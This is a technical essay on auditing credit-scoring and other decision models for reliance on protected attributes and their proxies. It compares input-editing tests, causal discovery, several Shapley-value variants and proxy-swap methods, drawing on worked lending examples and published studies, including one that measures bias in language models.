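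The lender created this cancellation on purpose. The covariance of any linear score aX + cA with A is proportional to 0.5a + c, so making the score independent of A requires c = −0.5a. If the lender wants to keep using income, the model must also use A. A training procedure that enforces equal group averages can therefore find this solution without anyone specifying it. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) similarly warns that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the predictions.

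Learning a graph makes matters worse. PC and FCI find A and Ŷ independent, delete the link between them, and conclude that income must be a collider. PC draws A → X ← Ŷ, which makes the score a cause of income. FCI, with Ŷ barred from causing anything, returns

A o→ X ↔ Ŷ

Under Sani and colleagues' reading, neither A nor income causes the score, although the lender computes the score from only those two inputs. Their method assumes faithfulness, which this model violates.

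CONDOR's conditional test would flag the model, because A and Ŷ are strongly dependent given income. But they are independent overall, so the model falls in the cell of the table that Ferrara and colleagues call causally impossible. Their proof takes every independence as evidence that no open path exists, which amounts to assuming faithfulness. An auditor who trusted the table might dismiss the result as a statistical error, when it arose because somebody adjusted the model to equalise the groups.

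With logged data alone, a greedy score-based search would do better than PC here if the auditor requires Ŷ to come last. It first adds an arrow from income to Ŷ, because income predicts the score. It then adds an arrow from A to Ŷ, because that improves the fit further. The search would still miss a model that combines two inputs by exclusive-or, for the same reason as before.

The thesis proposes another check, the Equal Treatment Inspector, which trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the Shapley values for each prediction. In this example, A contributes −0.5A to the score, measured from the average applicant, so the classifier would succeed easily. However, it would also do better than chance on a model that used only income, because income is correlated with A. The check therefore can't distinguish direct reliance on A from the use of a correlated input.

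### Changing one input directly

An auditor with query access can avoid these problems by changing one input, holding the others fixed and comparing the outputs. For the model with equal averages, raising A by one unit lowers the score by 0.5. For the model that reads region, changing region from north to south lowers the score by 0.2, and changing postcode alone does not change it.

Sani and colleagues describe two real uses of this kind of test. In the first, researchers compared a commercial skin cancer classifier's output on the same images with and without violet markings on the skin, and found that the markings strongly affected whether it classified a lesion as cancerous. In the second, Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun", but the label changed to "monocular" after someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige.

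An auditor who can set a model's inputs directly doesn't need to learn a causal graph to find which ones the model relies on. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) points out that a model's inputs always cause its prediction, but rarely cause the true attribute it predicts. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) likewise treats a classifier as a two-level causal model in which the inputs determine the output. The auditor therefore knows in advance that any arrows run from inputs to output, and only has to find out which inputs make a difference. Correlations among the inputs don't matter, because the auditor sets the values instead of waiting for them to vary.

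Editing each of 20 inputs once in 1,000 past applications takes 21,000 model runs, including 1,000 for the original scores. SAGE can need about half as many for a single record and a single order of the inputs. The auditor may need several edits per application for an input like age, because if the model treats all ages under 65 alike, changing 40 to 50 won't affect the score. Reporting the average absolute change also helps, since increases for some applicants can cancel decreases for others.

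Rare rules are harder to find. If an edit would change the score of only one applicant in 1,000, an auditor who tests 300 randomly chosen applications has a 74% chance of missing the effect. The auditor would need to test about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. An auditor who suspects a particular rule can search more efficiently by choosing applications that should trigger it.

**Unrealistic combinations.** Changing region without changing postcode produces an application that no real person could submit. The result still shows which column the model reads, but if the model is complicated, its scores on impossible applications may reveal little about how it treats real ones. The system might also reject the application, or undo the edit by recalculating region from postcode before scoring. As with duplicate columns, the auditor should also change region and postcode together, and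 report the results of both tests.

Images make this harder, because a realistic edit changes many pixels at once. Sani and colleagues suggest checking their findings by altering X-rays to show fluid around the lung and only the other changes that the fluid would cause. In 2020 they expected that advances in generative models might soon make such edits possible.

A yes-or-no decision may change only when several inputs are edited together. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes an applicant whom a model classifies as high risk. When the five inputs were treated as independent, no single change reversed the classification, but changing any two of the first, third and fourth inputs did. An auditor who tested only single edits on this applicant might conclude that the model relied on none of the inputs. Testing single edits on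 other applications helps, because changing the first input reverses the decision for someone who already has the third input changed.

When the same analysis let a change in the first input affect the others, changing that input alone was enough. This answers a different question, like what would happen if a borrower took a training course and then earned more, and it requires a causal graph of the inputs. Testing reliance doesn't require one, because the auditor holds the other inputs fixed.

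## Proxies for a protected attribute

A lender that is not allowed to use ethnic group (A) will usually leave it out of the model, so the auditor has no ethnicity input to edit. Testing whether Ŷ ⟂ A | X doesn't help either. The inputs X determine the score Ŷ, so the independence holds for every model that doesn't take A as an input, regardless of how it treats different ethnic groups.

In the lending data, the penalising lender's average scores differ by 0.30 between the two ethnic groups. Income accounts for 0.18 of this gap and the southern penalty for the other 0.12. To find the penalty's contribution, the auditor has to examine the inputs that stand in for ethnic group.

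### What counts as a proxy

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a proxy as a descendant of the protected attribute A in a causal graph, one that people have decided should not affect the prediction, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. It is easy to change the name on an application, but nobody can assign race at random, and it is hard even to say what changing someone's race would mean.

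They also define resolving variables, which A influences in a way that people accept. At Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who thinks department choice is a legitimate reason for the difference would label it a resolving variable. A lender would probably label income a resolving variable too.

A model shows proxy discrimination if setting everyone's proxy P to a different value would change the distribution of scores:

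P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) ≠ P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for some values p and p′

Here do(P = p) means changing the proxy in the real world, which also changes anything the proxy causes. In the lending graph, postcode doesn't cause any other model input, so the lender can avoid proxy discrimination by dropping postcode. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that this works whenever no directed path leads from the proxy to another feature.

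When there is such a path, their definition can conflict with a test of reliance. Suppose better neighbourhoods offer better-paid jobs, and income rises by 0.4 for each unit of a neighbourhood index. If the score is income alone, moving someone up one unit still raises their score by 0.4. The lender can cancel this effect by adding the index to the score with a weight of −0.4, as in the model adjusted for equal group averages. The new model has no proxy discrimination under their definition, but it relies on the proxy.

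Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, look for proxies inside the model's code. They split the program into an intermediate computation and the rest. The program has proxy use if some intermediate result meets two conditions:

- **Association.** The result U and the protected attribute A predict each other. The measure is 1 − [H(U | A) + H(A | U)] / H(U, A), where H is entropy. It is 0 for independent variables and 1 when each determines the other.
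- **Influence.** The result affects the output. The measure is the chance that the output changes when the program uses the result from a randomly chosen other person.

The auditor sets a threshold for each. The association has to hold in both directions because a model's inputs, if there are enough of them, can usually predict any protected class when combined, so a one-way rule would flag most models.

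In the lending data, postcode's association with ethnic group is 0.16. Its influence on decisions depends on the lender's cutoff. If the lender accepts scores above 0.65, all high earners pass and postcode has no influence. If the cutoff is 0.8, only northern high earners pass, and postcode's influence is 0.25. Income has the same association with ethnic group, and the same influence at the 0.8 cutoff. These statistics don't distinguish the acceptable input from the unacceptable one, and Datta and colleagues leave that judgement to people.

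Detecting proxy use can require the program's code, because input-output behaviour can hide it. In one example, a retailer infers from purchases which customers are pregnant and sends them adverts for baby products. It also sends the adverts to customers who aren't pregnant and never look at adverts. Receiving the adverts is then unrelated to pregnancy, although the program still infers pregnancy and acts on it.

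Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition of proxy use based only on input-output behaviour can satisfy four reasonable conditions together. For example, let A be a yes-or-no attribute, let U be an unrelated coin flip, and let X be 1 when A and U differ and 0 otherwise. A model that outputs whether A and X differ uses A explicitly, so it should count as proxy use. Replacing A with a perfect reconstruction from X and U shouldn't change the verdict, but the resulting model always outputs U. Dropping the unused input X shouldn't change the verdict either, yet the model then reads only an unrelated coin flip, so it can't be using A.

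### Listing candidates, then skipping them

If the auditor has a sample that records A, they can add A to the learned graph even though the model doesn't read it. One search from A then finds every input d-connected to it when no other variable is known. In the lending graph, these are income and postcode.

The list should also include inputs that are connected to A but aren't its descendants. A surname and an ethnic group both come from a person's parents, so a surname can reveal ethnic group without being an effect of it. The auditor can also run the search conditioning on the accepted inputs. Given income, postcode is still connected to ethnic group, so it carries information about ethnic group that income doesn't. An input that depended only on income, such as the size of someone's car loan, would drop off the list.

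The skipping rule undoes this work because it sets postcode's term to zero whenever income comes first. If income and postcode are the penalising lender's only inputs, postcode's SAGE value is −0.0079 and its d-SAGE value is −0.0035. Pure proxies, which reveal ethnic group but add nothing to the prediction of repayment, are the inputs the rule skips most often. The program should therefore never skip the inputs on this list.

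### Two ways to leave an input out

Even with nothing skipped, an attribution depends on how the program handles unknown inputs. Researchers have argued about this mainly for SHAP, which divides up a single prediction. The value of a coalition S is then the model's average output when the program knows only the inputs in S, and there are two ways to take that average:

- Conditional sampling takes the known inputs into account, as in the restricted model: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
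- Marginal sampling draws the unknown inputs from the whole population, ignoring the known ones: E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

According to *shapr* (2025), which presents software for computing conditional SHAP values, the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined the values with the conditional average but suggested computing them with the marginal average.

The two methods give different results for an applicant from group 1 who earns well and lives in the north. The calculation for this table includes ethnic group, although neither model uses it as an input. The values in each column add up to the applicant's score minus the average score.

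| | Income-only model: conditional | Income-only model: marginal | Penalising model: conditional | Penalising model: marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group | 0.036 | 0 | 0.060 | 0 |
| Income | 0.096 | 0.150 | 0.108 | 0.150 |
| Postcode | 0.018 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.100 |

Marginal sampling identifies the inputs each model uses. Conditional sampling shows that the penalising model's scores are related to ethnic group, but it also assigns positive values to ethnic group and postcode for a model that uses neither.

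Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal sampling in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the entries typed into the program. Changing one entry doesn't change the person or the other entries, so the other entries should keep their usual distribution. In their example, two inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1, and the model returns the first. The second input gets a conditional value of plus or minus a quarter and a marginal value of zero. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) makes the same point for linear models, where an input with a coefficient of zero always has a marginal value of zero but may have a nonzero conditional value unless it is independent of the other inputs.

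Janzing and colleagues also tested both kinds of value on linear models, using simulated data and 10,299 smartphone sensor records. They treated the coefficient times the input's difference from its mean as the correct answer. Marginal values came closer to it, but this result was almost guaranteed because the formula is the marginal value for a linear model.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional sampling because marginal sampling runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, where its output may be meaningless. They simulated 10,000 records with 20 features that normally agree. In 1% of the records, the first five features disagreed with the rest. A model detected these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the five largest Shapley values. Marginal Shapley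 values failed to do this for a quarter of outliers with very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often.

Frye and colleagues' other main experiment is closer to an audit. They trained a neural network to predict whether people in census data earned over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. The marginal value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional value hardly changed. They conclude that marginal values can hide dependence on a sensitive attribute.

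If the new network ignores the sex entry, zero correctly measures its reliance on that entry. But the network may now get the same information from other inputs, or sex may have affected few predictions in the first place. The conditional value would be positive in both cases, so an auditor can't use it to distinguish them.

As with SAGE, an optimal model's conditional values describe how well each input predicts the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this on drug-use data by training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten inputs. The gains in accuracy from retraining agreed with the conditional values of a single model. This is useful for studying drug use, but it means that a good model's values mostly describe the data.

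Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each method suits a different purpose. For the case of a bank explaining its decisions, they trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with those with the largest Shapley values. Following the marginal values reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional values. This model was also linear (on the log-odds scale), so the marginal ranking again had a built-in advantage, but that advantage is appropriate when the goal is to learn what would change the bank's decision.

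The paper's other case is a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40 because the fitted model used some genes and ignored others that were correlated with them. A biologist wants to know about all 40, including those the model ignored.

Chen and colleagues point out that conditional values can also be calculated for a feature outside the model. They predicted mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index had a positive value even though it wasn't an input to the model. The same calculation with ethnic group would show whether a lender's scores depend on it. But in the table, ethnic group has a positive value even for the income-only model, so the result can't by itself show that a lender did anything wrong.

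### Passing credit along causal paths

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduced a third way to fill in the unknown inputs. The program imagines setting the known characteristics in the real world, and lets the change affect their descendants but not their causes:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* uses a model of salaries as an example. Age affects education, and both affect seniority. When the only known feature is that someone has a degree, marginal sampling ignores the degree's effect on seniority. Conditional sampling includes that effect but also changes the person's likely age, although giving someone a degree can't make them older. Causal sampling changes seniority but not age.

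For the same applicant as before, the lending graph gives these values:

| | Income-only model | Penalising model |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| Income | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0.070 |

Postcode now gets zero in the model that doesn't use it, because moving someone north doesn't raise their income in this graph. Ethnic group still gets credit for its effects through other inputs. Belonging to group 1 raises the expected score by 0.09 through income in both models, and by another 0.06 through postcode in the penalising model. Half of each effect goes to ethnic group and half to the input that passes it on. Asymmetric Shapley values, an alternative, use only orders in which causes come before their effects, so ethnic group would get the full 0.09 in the first model and 0.15 in the penalising model.

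These values show how A reaches the score, but people still have to decide whether the path through income is acceptable. Computing the values also requires arrows that point the right way, which the skipping rule doesn't need. *CAGE* (2024) extends causal Shapley values to whole populations and takes the causal structure as given. Like SAGE, it measures predictive performance, so an auditor could again miss reliance that doesn't help prediction.

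Two recent papers make causal values more practical. Earlier methods needed a separate formula for each coalition, and sometimes separate trained models to estimate the parts of a formula. The method in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations* trains one simulator of the whole causal system and uses it for every coalition. It allows some hidden common causes but requires a known causal graph. It can explain either a model's output or a real-world outcome such as repayment. An auditor has to choose the model's output, because explanations of repayment would be the same for both lenders.

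In *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* (2026), Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues learn the graph and report a list of values that covers every graph in the equivalence class. For ethnic group, income and postcode, the class contains three graphs. In the income-only model, ethnic group's value is 0.045 if it causes both of the others, 0.036 if postcode causes ethnic group and ethnic group causes income, and zero if income causes ethnic group and ethnic group causes postcode. Only the first graph makes sense here, so the auditor can discard the other two. They found that in most settings their values were on average closer to the true causal values than marginal or conditional values were, even when the algorithm learned the wrong class.

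### Rankings that change on retraining

Many audits rank the inputs and check whether a suspected proxy is near the top. Caraker and colleagues proved that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Their theorem assumes only that, for any two inputs in a correlated group, each is more important than the other in some possible model. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say postcode above income. A stable ranking has to keep that order for every model. But income is more important in at least one model, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

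They argue that the assumption holds when two inputs play interchangeable roles in the data and random training favours neither. Their survey of 77 public datasets is a useful check because real inputs are rarely interchangeable. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each dataset and looked at pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if the less common order of any such pair appeared in more than 10% of the models.

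| Inputs in dataset | Datasets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |

A dataset with more inputs has more pairs that could be unstable, which probably explains part of the increase. Most pairs in a large dataset may still keep their order.

Caraker and colleagues apply the theorem to proxy audits. If a proxy and an ordinary input are strongly correlated and about equally important, an audit of one trained model has about a one-half chance of flagging the proxy. They conclude that the result depends on the random seed, not on the model's actual reliance.

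That conclusion goes too far for an audit of a deployed model, whose seed is already fixed. If one seed produces a model that relies heavily on postcode and another produces one that relies on income, auditors of the two models should report different findings. The theorem does show that an audit of last year's model gives little information about a retrained one, and that a proxy's rank is a poor summary of the lender's training procedure.

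The result also depends on the two inputs being close in importance. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the order flipped 48% of the time when the true coefficients were 1.05 and 0.95, but never when they were 1.10 and 0.90. Elsewhere in the same paper, the estimated gap needed for a stable order at this correlation is much larger, nearly a factor of two.

When averaging over retrained models still doesn't rank some inputs reliably, one approach is to report those inputs as a tied group. An explanation for a rejected borrower might then give income and debt-to-income ratio as joint reasons, instead of naming only the one that ranked first. An auditor can use the same grouping when testing a single model.

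### Swapping all the proxies at once

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, tested several proxies together. They showed four language models pairs of simulated patients and asked which patient should have priority. Some fields always predicted medical risk. Others, the proxies, differed between two hidden groups, and the researchers controlled how strongly they predicted that risk. The prompt never mentioned the group.

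For each pair, they replaced all of one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group, and kept the remaining fields fixed. They then measured the average change in the probability that the model chose that patient. For comparison, they repeated this with a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the 80 labelled examples the language model had seen.

When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero. The change was 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. With a correct graph, d-SAGE would skip the terms that could show this behaviour.

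Making the proxies informative hardly changed how much the models used them. For each extra point of reliance in the regression, the reliance of Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen rose by about 0.05 points on average. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the regression's was zero and 21 when the regression's was 23. An audit that measured only the change in decisions would have treated these two cases as nearly the same, although DeepSeek's reliance was excessive only in the first.

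How a field was displayed also mattered. Wu and Xiao split the useless proxies into four bands and labelled them either as levels 1 to 4 or with arbitrary two-letter codes.

| Model | Levels 1 to 4 | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

The difference was clear in every model except DeepSeek, where it could have been due to chance. The models may treat a higher level as a sign of greater need. If so, ordered fields such as income bands and area deprivation scores would be good to test first.

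A small average effect can hide a strong response to a particular value. Wu and Xiao tested Sonnet on real hospital records with two unordered fields, insurer and admission source. Swapping them according to race changed its choices by 0.2 points on average. But changing one patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid moved the probability by 40 points, compared with 10 under the rule they had set.

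### Neutralising a list of proxies

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) checks individual decisions with two queries. The first gets the applicant's score. The second gets the score after setting every listed proxy to the value for the group with the higher success rate. If the decision changes, the program flags it for human review.

Barach tested this on models trained on the Adult census data and COMPAS. Of 14,653 decisions in the Adult test set, 8.0% changed, and 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances. The size of the score change separated changed from unchanged decisions with an area under the curve of 0.963. A high value is expected, because the two queries that give the score change also determine which decisions count as changed.

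The listed "proxies" in these tests were actually indicators of race, sex and being over forty, so the experiment tested direct use of protected attributes. The models could still use other inputs correlated with those attributes. Reversing every flagged decision in the Adult data raised women's selection rate from 8% of men's to 45%, still below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to inputs classed as merit, such as education and working hours.

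The method detects only what the auditor lists. If they list postcode for the penalising lender, the second query reveals the 0.2 deduction for every southerner. If they leave it out, every applicant's score stays the same, so the audit finds nothing.

### Testing groups of inputs, and predicting A

An auditor who starts with a broad list of candidates should test related inputs together as well as separately. Suppose the lender splits the southern penalty equally between postcode, region and a neighbourhood index. Editing any one changes the score by about 0.07, and each might rank low in an attribution report, but editing all three together changes the score by the full 0.2.

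To measure how much the proxies, taken together, matter for ethnicity, the auditor can use a swap like Wu and Xiao's. For each applicant, they replace the whole set of proxy values with values drawn from people in the other ethnic group who have the same income, then submit the application again. For the penalising lender, this lowers the average score in group 1 by 0.12 and raises it in group 2 by the same amount, which is the part of the gap that income doesn't explain. The swap doesn't change the income-only model's scores. The auditor needs a sample that records ethnic group, but doesn't need repayment records or a causal graph.

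The second test is whether a classifier can predict ethnic group (A) from the inputs the model uses. The auditor edits inputs to find which ones the model uses, then trains the classifier on those. One measure of success is how often the classifier gives a random member of group 1 a higher probability of being in group 1 than it gives a random member of group 2, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scores 0.80 using income, the income-only model's single input, and 0.90 using income and postcode.

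The 0.80 for the income-only model shows why the auditor needs a baseline. If the lender may use income, the relevant figure is how well the other inputs predict ethnic group among people with the same income. That figure is 0.5 for the income-only model, which has no other inputs, and 0.80 for the penalising model. A high figure matters only if those inputs also change the score, which the swap measures.

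An auditor who has only logged data can run the same classifier on the score alone, within each income band. This test would detect the southern penalty, but it could miss a system like the retailer's, where a second rule hides the first. Testing the inputs avoids this problem if the system infers the attribute from only a few of them. If it uses hundreds of purchases, the auditor may need the code to find the step that makes the inference.
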